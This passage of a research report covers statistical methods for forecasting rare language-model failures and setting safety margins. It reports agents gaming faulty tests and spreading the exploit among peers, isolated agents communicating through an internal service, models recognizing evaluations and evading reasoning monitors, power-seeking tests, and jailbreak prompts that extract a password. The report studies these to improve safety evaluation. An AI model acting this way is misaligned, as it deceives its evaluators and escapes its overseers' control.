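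Missed failures usually distort the estimated rate less than false alarms do. A judge that overlooks 30% of failures at random makes the estimate 30% too low, which is a small error when the possible rates span several orders of magnitude. The error is larger if the judge misses one kind of failure entirely. Williams and colleagues point out that detecting deception often depends on a model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning, which future models may not do.

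People can correct the false alarms by reviewing only the flagged answers, about 1,000 in the example of a million ordinary answers. With importance sampling, they can start with the flagged answers that have the largest weights, since those affect the estimate most. Finding missed failures is much harder because they are scattered among the roughly 999,000 answers the judge did not flag.

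## Forecasting the worst case from a small test

A developer might test thousands of prompts before releasing a model, but users may send billions, and the riskiest of those are probably riskier than anything in the test. The developer can still learn something about them from the test, because even among prompts that never produced a failure, some came much closer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in sets up to 900 times larger than their tests.

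### Extending a straight line

Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. It deals with variation between prompts and has four steps:

1. The evaluator samples test prompts at random and measures each one's failure probability, p.
2. The evaluator converts every p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Riskier prompts get higher scores.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, the evaluator estimates S(ψ), the share of all prompts that would score above ψ.
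4. The evaluator fits a straight line to those ten points, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, and extends it to rarer prompts.

Among n prompts, about one should score above the level where S = 1/n. Replacing log S with −log n and solving for the score gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper mistakenly prints a minus sign before b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The evaluator converts the result back into a failure probability using p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

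Suppose the fitted line puts the riskiest of 100 prompts at one failure in a million answers, and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts at one in 10,000. Between those two sizes, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two-thirds. Extending the line repeats that step:

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Score ψ | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
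| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Here a is about −5.7 and b about −19.5. In general, −ln p is proportional to n^(1/a), which is a power law in the number of prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums. If the distribution of the highest of many independent draws settles into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape must belong to one of three families. In the Gumbel family, S falls exponentially at high scores, so log S is a straight line. Very high scores are more common in the second family, and scores in the third have a maximum.

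Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel family by analogy with pretraining, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Loss is an average of −log p, and searching through more prompts for the riskiest one resembles further optimization. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the tail is straight for any particular model.

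### Three measures of risk

The fitted line can answer three different questions about a large set of prompts. The *worst-query risk* is the highest failure probability among them. The *behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

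Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, and each is sent once, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of all three on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a version of Claude that does not refuse such tasks to write 100,000 prompts for each question. For worst-query risk, they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They usually defined p as the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because they could calculate this directly from the model's token probabilities.

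They compared the method with a baseline that assumes the scores of all prompts follow a normal distribution. The baseline calculates the mean and standard deviation of every score in the test and works out the risk in a larger set from those two numbers. Both forecasts therefore start from the same test, but the Gumbel-tail method fits its line only to the ten highest scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

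| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The highest scores clearly contain information that the mean and standard deviation miss. When Jones and colleagues increased the test from 100 prompts to 1,000, the baseline's average error for worst-query risk fell only from 2.4 to 2.3, while the Gumbel-tail error fell from 2.0 to 1.3. A larger test measures the mean and standard deviation more precisely, but it can't correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the tail. With only 100 prompts, the ten highest scores are a tenth of the test and may not be far enough into the tail to show its shape.

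The Gumbel-tail forecasts were still rough, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average and account for much of the overall error.

The two methods differ most on behavior frequency because small errors in the line have large effects there. Suppose that in the worked example, each tenfold increase in prompts really multiplies −ln p by 0.6 instead of two-thirds. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts then has a failure probability of 0.4% rather than 0.2%, but the share of prompts that fail more than half the time is 20 times larger, at one in 120 million rather than one in 2.4 billion.

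The direction of the error also matters for safety. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. Even a perfectly known Q(n) would underestimate the maximum about 63% of the time, because each of the n prompts has a 1-in-n chance of exceeding it, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The 34% rate therefore suggests that the fitted lines tend to be too high.

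### How realistic the tests were

The probability that a model outputs one fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because the model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a key word anywhere. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The naive forecast, which assumed that the highest failure probability in the test would remain the highest in the larger set, was off by 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3. When the highest failure probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the rise above 50% in 75% of cases.

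They also tried the method on ordinary use. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the misaligned option in 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned option more than 50% likely. In those cases, the error was 0.19 for the method and 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods forecast combined scores for ten questions at a time about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may also be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

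Angell and colleagues dropped the fixed sentence and used importance sampling to estimate directly how often a model gives any harmful answer. They randomly split 7,725 reworded harmful requests, using 30% as the test and the rest as unseen prompts. They used the share of test prompts above a given failure probability to forecast the chance that at least one of n unseen prompts would exceed it, and the forecasts matched the unseen prompts well. This was an easy check, though, because the unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large and, with 25 rewordings of each request, both sets probably contained versions of the same requests.

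Jones and colleagues used only models from 2024 and never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand. Forecasting for a billion prompts from a test of 1,000 would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also gave no error bars for individual forecasts, and they always drew the test and the larger set from the same source of prompts. Real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and some deliberately search for weaknesses. Eshra and colleagues found very different failure rates with different prompt generators, so the source can matter a lot.

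### Why a forecast misses

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors of the Gumbel-tail method come from. They compare the forecast with the highest score that actually occurs in a larger set of prompts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing inputs

Noise arises because the evaluator doesn't know how rare the highest test scores are. The usual estimate is that a share i/(M + 1) of all prompts would exceed the i-th highest of M test scores. In a test of 999 prompts, the top score counts as a one-in-1,000 event, though by chance it might be one in 300 or one in 5,000. On a logarithmic scale, the highest scores are rarer on average than this estimate implies, and the gap is largest for the top score. Scores then seem to rise with rarity faster than they do, so the line is too steep and the forecast tends to be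 too high. This is consistent with the low rate of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found.

This noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from a scaling factor for the steepness of the tail. With ten scores and a tenfold extrapolation, the average overestimate is 0.79 times the tail's slope (the rise in score for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of n). In the worked example, an error of that size would turn a forecast of 0.2% into about 0.5%. Estimating the rarity of the top scores with a different rule can remove the average error, but not the random variation around it.

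The curvature term appears when log S is not a straight line. The forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly as prompts get rarer, and too low if they rise faster and faster. Unlike the noise, this error depends on the model.

The last term covers rare kinds of prompt that the test doesn't contain. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works well on the model. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment with 100,000 prompts will contain about ten. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. No forecasting method can correct this from ordinary prompts alone if their scores carry no information about the trick.

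A change in users' prompts can have the same effect even if it barely shows up in ordinary statistics. Schwarzer and Niekum prove this by replacing a share of 2/n of the prompts with much riskier ones. For large n, standard measures of the difference between the old and new prompts are close to zero. But a set of n new prompts has an 86% chance of containing at least one of the riskier ones, so its worst case is likely to be much worse.

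### Eleven models on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on 85,601 real English user prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. They counted an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word, and could calculate the probability of failure exactly from the probabilities of the first token.

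They fitted each line to a random test of 44 prompts, used it to forecast the highest failure probability in larger sets, and repeated this 200 times for each combination of sizes. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some of those sizes. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, it was too low by a median factor that ranged from 5 for the one-billion-parameter Gemma model to 246 for the largest one. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

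These factors describe the worst size for each model, so they overstate the typical error and don't allow a fair comparison between models. The tests were also very small. Ten scores out of 44 cover almost a quarter of the prompts, which is too many to represent an extreme tail.

A separate analysis of Qwen3-0.6B suggests that the size of the test affects whether forecasts are too low or too high. Schwarzer and Niekum used a similar score and forecast the highest score in sets ten times larger than the test. On average, the forecasts were clearly too low with tests of 1,000 prompts, close to correct with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. The overestimate with 25,000 is partly an effect of the setup, because the larger set consisted of 250,000 draws from a pool of only 121,097 prompts, so the highest score could not keep rising as the line did. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that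 the method always errs in the same direction. Other scores, including reply length and a rating of prompt toxicity, gave overestimates with tests of 5,000 prompts.

### Training a model to fit the line

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the models, rather than the forecasting method, to make the method work better. During fine-tuning, their software randomly splits a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. It fits the line to the highest scores in the test set, measures how far the line misses the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the squared error. It repeats this with new random splits so that the model can't simply adapt to one test set.

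A model could also learn to match the line by becoming more dangerous, since raising the failure probabilities in the test set would correct a forecast that is too low. To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum use only the parts of each weight change that would lower a prompt's risk score. A further penalty keeps the model's ordinary behavior close to the original.

One of the two main experiments was a password game. Qwen3-0.6B receives a password in its system prompt, along with an order to keep it secret, and every user prompt then tries to make the model give the password away. Specially optimized prompts, which are much more effective than the rest, make up 0.32% of the collection. A test of 44 prompts therefore usually contains none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. Before training, forecasts were typically off by a factor of almost 60 (about 1.8 orders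 of magnitude). After training, they were typically off by a factor of less than 2 (about 0.26 orders of magnitude). Averaged over ten training seeds, the squared error on new passwords fell about 60-fold.

Training the model simply to leak less reduced the squared error of the forecasts by less than a factor of six, as did correcting the original model's forecasts based on their past errors. The new method and the simpler training both lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the new method's main advantage was more accurate forecasts rather than greater safety.

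The other main experiment used a small neural network that moves through a grid toward a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about one in 700 has many. The risk score was the network's regret, meaning how much worse its route was than the best possible one. Training for predictability cut the squared forecast error 14-fold, slightly less than the 15-fold cut from ordinary training to perform better. After a correction for past errors, the reduction was 52-fold with training for predictability and 26-fold with ordinary training. Training for predictability also reduced the worst regret to less than a third of its original value.

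The password result held in several further checks. With a stricter system prompt and new optimized prompts, the squared error fell at least 131-fold on average at each of four model sizes up to eight billion parameters, though results varied greatly between seeds. Training also improved forecasts from five other methods that were not used in training. To check whether the models had just learned to leak the password later in a reply, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from versions of a four-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version in none.

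They also changed the source of the prompts, using only the mildest kind in the test and other kinds in deployment. Before training, this doubled the typical error to 3.7 orders of magnitude. Training reduced it to about 0.7, but the software had examples of both sources during training. In all these experiments, someone knew about the rare inputs and included them, so the results don't show that training helps with dangers nobody has thought of.

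### Whether an easily forecast model is safer

A worst-case forecast can be accurate because the model fails so often that there is little room for worse results. When Schwarzer and Niekum first played the password game with an eight-billion-parameter model, the riskiest prompt had at least a 99% chance of extracting the password in 16 of 21 cases. The forecasts' average squared error was less than half that for the smaller model, partly because a test of 44 prompts often already contained near-certain leaks.

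Training can also make a model more predictable in that way. One run had no rule against raising risk scores and used a single fixed split of the prompts. Its squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak on new passwords rose from about 11% to over 50%.

A model can become both predictable and harmless because it has stopped working. In the first training runs on the toxic WildChat prompts, forecasts improved in all 12 cases and the probability of an offensive first word fell almost to zero. But in the models that Schwarzer and Niekum checked, most replies to ordinary questions consisted of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behavior applied to the first token of the model's private reasoning, while the risk score came from the first token of its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method.

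Their later version limits how far each score can move and how much the scores can bunch together. With that version, Qwen3-0.6B still answered nearly all ordinary questions normally. The squared error fell 4.4-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, much less than in the main password experiment. The highest probability of a password leak also fell, by 2.6 orders of magnitude on average. Part of the improvement in the main experiment therefore depended on pushing all the risk scores far down.

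Safety training can also improve the worst case without making the forecast more accurate. This happens if the training lowers every prompt's failure probability but doesn't change the shape of the tail. An accurate forecast is useful even when a model is dangerous, because it can persuade a developer not to release the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum penalize forecasts that are too high as heavily as those that are too low. They argue that developers can't depend on accidental overestimates for caution, but can deliberately add a margin to an accurate forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes an adjustable scoring rule that lets an evaluator penalize underestimates more than overestimates. The two ideas are compatible if the evaluator uses this rule to choose between forecasting methods and adds any margin afterwards.

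### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

The Gumbel-tail method focuses on prompts with unusually high probabilities. When someone tries the same problems many times, unusually low probabilities matter instead, because the easy problems soon produce a success and the remaining ones have almost no chance of success on each attempt.

On a single problem with success probability p, the chance of no success in k independent attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. But earlier experiments found that the average over many problems falls much more slowly, as a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

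Suppose success probabilities vary between problems with density f(p). The average chance of no success is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, only very small values of p contribute much, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). If the density near zero is c·p^(b−1), the integral becomes approximately

c ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = c·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The more nearly impossible problems there are, the smaller the exponent b and the slower the progress. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the density near zero must have this form if the average follows such a power law.

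Take two invented sets of problems on which a model succeeds in a third of single attempts. In the first set, every problem has a success probability of one-third. In the second, the density is 0.5·p^(−0.5), so b is 0.5 and many problems are very hard:

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, equal difficulty | Unsolved, varied difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 100 | almost none | 9% |
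| 10,000 | almost none | 0.9% |

A forecaster who knew only the average of one-third could not tell these cases apart. When problems vary in difficulty, cutting the number of unsolved problems to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on existing results from Pythia models attempting 128 math problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, the average followed a power law, and the success probabilities clustered near zero, as the explanation requires. Researchers who study attacks on safety training have reported similar power laws for repeated attempts to obtain harmful answers. The exception was a model that produced harmful answers to every prompt, so none of the prompts were nearly impossible.

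Researchers usually forecast the result of many attempts by plotting the average against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the success probabilities of the individual problems and calculated the average from that. In simulated data with a known true exponent b, their estimate of b had about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line estimate. Here too, information about spread improved a forecast of an average.

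*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found faults in both approaches. A straight line fitted to a few attempts can follow a temporary trend. Suppose the share of problems unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term dominates at the start, but it shrinks faster, so the second dominates later. A line through the results for 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.5% of problems will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 5%. Schaeffer and colleagues' fit sorted problems into bins of unequal width, which made hard problems look more common than they were.

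Kazdan and colleagues assume that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. Near zero, a beta density has the form c·p^(b−1), so the fit includes an estimate of the exponent. They also make more attempts on problems that look hard. They made forecasts from 10,000 attempts in total and checked them against 10,000 attempts on every problem. Their forecasts were at least as accurate as those of the older methods for every model and sampling budget they tested.

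Such forecasts still depend heavily on the assumed curve. Kazdan and colleagues' formula for the best use of a sampling budget puts the most samples on problems with a success probability of about 1 in 2,000 when the goal is to forecast 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts at such a problem has a 95% chance of seeing no success. An impossible problem would give the same result, but the unsolved share would then eventually stop falling.

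The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that the probability of success on each problem stays fixed. So it doesn't cover a programming agent that reads the error message from each failed attempt before trying again, or a person who rewrites a request after each refusal.

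## Turning a forecast of spread into a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between a forecast of risky behavior and the level a developer considers unacceptable. Uncertainty reduces that distance, and a forecast of spread lets the developer calculate by how much. The calculation is simple for ordinary variation between training runs, but for rare failures it depends on assumptions that often don't hold in real use.

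### A margin for the next training run

Suppose a developer trains five models from one recipe with different seeds and scores each for risky behavior, with higher scores being worse. The scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 3, and the developer won't release a model that scores above 60. The margin looks like 10 points, but the next model probably won't score exactly 50. An upper prediction bound, the one-sided version of a prediction interval, is a score that the next run should stay below with a chosen probability:

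upper bound = mean + t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of runs. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the error in estimating s from a few runs. For a probability of 95% and five runs, t is 2.13. The bound is 50 + 2.13 × 3 × √1.2, or about 57, so only 3 of the 10 points remain.

The 1 under the square root represents the new run's own deviation from the average, and 1/n represents the error in the measured average. A developer who left out the 1 would get an upper bound for the average, about 53, and would think the margin was 7 points. Treating 3 as the exact standard deviation also understates the risk. If scores followed a normal distribution with exactly this average and standard deviation, about one run in 2,300 would exceed 60. Under the t-distribution, the chance is about one in 50.

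Training more models lowers the bound, as this table shows for runs with the same mean and standard deviation:

| Runs | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.1 | 74.1 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 62.3 |
| 10 | 55.8 | 58.9 |
| 20 | 55.3 | 57.8 |
| Unlimited | 54.9 | 57.0 |

A developer who wants 99% confidence can't meet the limit of 60 with five runs but can with ten. Using more than 20 runs helps little, because the remaining margin reflects real differences between models.

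These bounds cover one future run. A simple and cautious way to be 95% sure that the next ten runs all score below the limit is to use the 99.5% bound for each, which is 65 when calculated from five runs. The formula also assumes roughly normal scores, so it does not account for a separate cluster of bad runs that did not appear in the first five.

If the developer hasn't yet trained any models from the recipe, the average is itself a forecast. Suppose the developer expects an average of 50 and takes the standard deviation of 3 from five runs of an earlier recipe. Suppose also that the errors in its past forecasts of averages had a standard deviation of 5 points. Variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 5²), or 5.8. The 95% bound is about 60, which leaves no margin. Halving the spread between runs would recover about 1 point, while halving the error in forecasts of the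 average would recover about 3. In this example, even a perfect forecast of spread would add little to the margin.

### A margin for rare failures

For rare failures, a safety margin is more useful as a ratio than as a number of percentage points. A model that fails on one query in ten million and answers a billion queries a day will fail about 100 times a day. If the failures are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of only 10. But if the forecast rate could be ten times too high or too low, the expected count could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Forecast errors can be even larger, since the Gumbel-tail method's estimate of the worst prompt's risk was off by a factor of 50 on average.

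Uncertainty about the rate also raises the number of failures a developer should plan for. If 10, 100 and 1,000 failures a day are equally likely, the expected number is 370. A developer who wants at most 100 failures a day, even if the forecast is ten times too low, needs a forecast of at most 10 a day, a failure rate of one in 100 million. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

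How many failures are acceptable depends on what each one costs:

acceptable failure rate = tolerable daily loss / (queries per day × loss per failure)

Suppose a company answers a billion queries a day and will tolerate an average loss of $10,000 a day from one kind of failure:

| Loss per failure | Failures allowed | Acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (a useless answer) | 100,000 a day | 1 in 10,000 |
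| $1,000 (deleted work) | 10 a day | 1 in 100 million |
| $10 million (a serious accident) | one every 2.7 years | 1 in a trillion |

An evaluator can measure the first rate in an afternoon, but no practical test can establish the last one. Allowing for a tenfold forecast error would make that rate ten times stricter.

The formula equates one accident costing $10 million with 100 million useless answers, which many people would reject. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which researchers at Princeton University sent to the US standards agency, argues that a system with rare but catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but always harmlessly. The researchers want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as the average. They also point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person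 checks its work but not when it acts alone.

Average quality can improve while severe failures become more common. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) compares reviewers' ratings before and after software updates to an agent in commercial use. After one update in April, the overall quality index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The comparison used only two batches of conversations on each side of the update, so it can't prove that the update caused either change. Still, it shows why a margin based on average quality may not protect against severe failures.

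### When failures are correlated

The 100 failures a day in the example would vary by only about 10 if each query failed independently. If the outcomes of any two queries have correlation r, the variance of the number of failures among n queries is

Var = n·p(1 − p)·(1 + (n − 1)·r)

The first part, n·p(1 − p), is the variance when failures are independent. The last factor appears because each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of queries adds a covariance of r·p(1 − p).

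With a billion queries, a correlation r of only one in a million makes the last factor about 1,000 and raises the standard deviation from 10 to 316. The average is still 100 failures a day, but most days would have far fewer, and an occasional day would have a thousand or more. No ordinary test could detect such a small correlation directly. A developer could still expect some correlation, because all copies of a model share the same weights, a faulty update reaches every user at once, and people tell each other about tricks that work.

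Correlation also weakens backup systems. If two agents each miss a problem with probability p, the chance that both miss it is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two checks each miss 1% of problems and their failures are independent, both miss the same problem in 1 case out of 10,000. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, both miss it in about 11 cases out of 10,000.

Agents that work together can also pass failures to one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code to satisfy particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke the rule against such code to pass the faulty test. Of the copies of GPT-5.6 Luna that worked alone, 7% cheated.

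Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code its six neighbors wrote in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

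A forecast based on isolated behavior would have predicted far too little cheating. In separate teams of 256, where agents saw no earlier work, 2 of 159 agents cheated. At that rate, about two of the 191 unplanted agents in each network would cheat, but by the last round an average of about 57 did.

The difference between 44% and 2% may partly reflect problems that tempt every agent in a network, not just the influence of neighbors. On a second problem, none of the other agents cheated despite the planted cheater. Vaid's controlled experiments are better evidence of influence because they changed only what an agent saw. Adding one cheat labeled "accepted" to a shared record of teammates' work raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted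 cheat. The strength of the correlation depends on the model and the task, so a forecaster can't assume that a value measured in one system applies to another.

Catching each cheat didn't make the agents independent again. When an AI reviewer checked the work, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. In one experiment with no labels on the work, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

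The effect could also carry over to later work. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks begin in ordinary use.

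Similar spread has occurred outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make it trivially true. The system automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found them. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 of its remaining problems. An evaluator who counted these as 34 independent successes would have missed that they all relied on the same flaw in the grading program.

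In July 2026, OpenAI research agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an internal software service as a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes exploits spreading among agents this way but cautions that the strength of the effect is unclear. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have misbehaved without it. Failures can cluster because one agent influences another or because both respond to the same temptation. The variance formula doesn't distinguish between these causes, but removing the message board would prevent only the failures caused by agents influencing one another.

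### When a model behaves differently in tests

A margin also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in testing. Models increasingly recognize tests, which could break that assumption. Suppose a model recognizes a share a of its tests, fails at rate q when it does, and fails at rate p otherwise, including in real use. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − a)·p + a·q

If the model recognizes 90% of tests and never fails those, the measured failure rate is a tenth of the real one. Repeating the tests would narrow the error bar around the wrong number. The model would also appear more consistent than it is.

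*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores mean safety is getting worse, because he expects test results to become more misleading over time. His conclusion is an inference, since a model can recognize a test and still behave as it normally would. But without some evidence from real use, a developer can't say how large the correction for test awareness should be.

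A model with a perfect test score may still fail sometimes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in a test based on an earlier security breach, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the test had 100 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The difference between the two models is far too large to be chance, so the test is much better evidence of improvement than of such failures no longer happening.

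### Comparing forecasts with what happened after release

The most direct way to choose a margin is to see how wrong earlier forecasts were. OpenAI can do this with its simulated deployments, which replay the openings of real conversations. After release, it makes the same measurements on real traffic and compares them with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues made 60 such comparisons, each for one kind of misbehavior in one of three models. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards, but made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were around tenfold or more.

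The simulation beat a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 cases. It won in only 3 of the 9 cases where the rate of a misbehavior changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between models, but in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by more, which is when a forecast matters most. For these larger changes, Williams and colleagues also predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a method based on deliberately difficult prompts. A developer can therefore have more confidence in a forecast that a problem will get worse than in the exact rate predicted.

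The researchers also separated two causes of error. First, they had GPT-5.4 reply to openings from its own real conversations and compared the result with its actual behavior. This isolates differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Second, they compared replies to those openings with replies to openings from GPT-5.2 conversations, which isolates the effect of using older conversations. The two errors multiply:

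total error factor = environment factor × conversation factor

If the environment halves the forecast and the older conversations raise it by 20%, the forecast is 0.6 times the true rate. The errors can also offset each other, so one accurate forecast doesn't prove the simulation is realistic. The hardest cases are agents that use tools, because their behavior depends on files, online services and other things a simulation has to imitate.

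A developer could set the margin equal to the worst past underestimate in such a record. If the next forecast resembles the earlier ones, the chance that it will be too low by more than any of the n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). With 60 independent forecasts, this margin would fail only 1.6% of the time. But the 60 comparisons come from three models, and forecasts for one model can share the same mistake. If forecasts for the same model always shared the same mistake, there would effectively be only three forecasts, and the chance of failure would be 25%.

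A margin that covers the worst past error can also be too wide for other forecasts. Williams and colleagues underestimated by a factor of about 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator. A tenfold margin wouldn't have been enough, but a 21-fold margin on every forecast would block many models whose forecasts were nearly right. Separate margins for different kinds of behavior would be more sensible, with a wider one for agents using tools, but each would be based on fewer past forecasts.

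OpenAI has continued the practice in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes a section on forecasting misaligned behavior in staff use of Codex, the company's coding agent. Outside evaluators can't easily repeat this work because user conversations are private. OpenAI has separately examined whether public chat data could be used instead. Without an independent check, the public has to trust the developer's choice of which failures to count.

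### How other industries set limits

Aviation regulators set stricter limits for worse consequences. For each way an aircraft's systems could fail, the usual targets in the United States and Europe are:

| Consequence | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

The last figure came from dividing an overall limit. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one catastrophic system failure per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and allotted each a hundredth of that limit.

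IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, works similarly. For systems that operate continuously, its lowest safety level allows a chance of dangerous failure between one in a million and one in 100,000 per hour, and its highest allows between one in a billion and one in 100 million.

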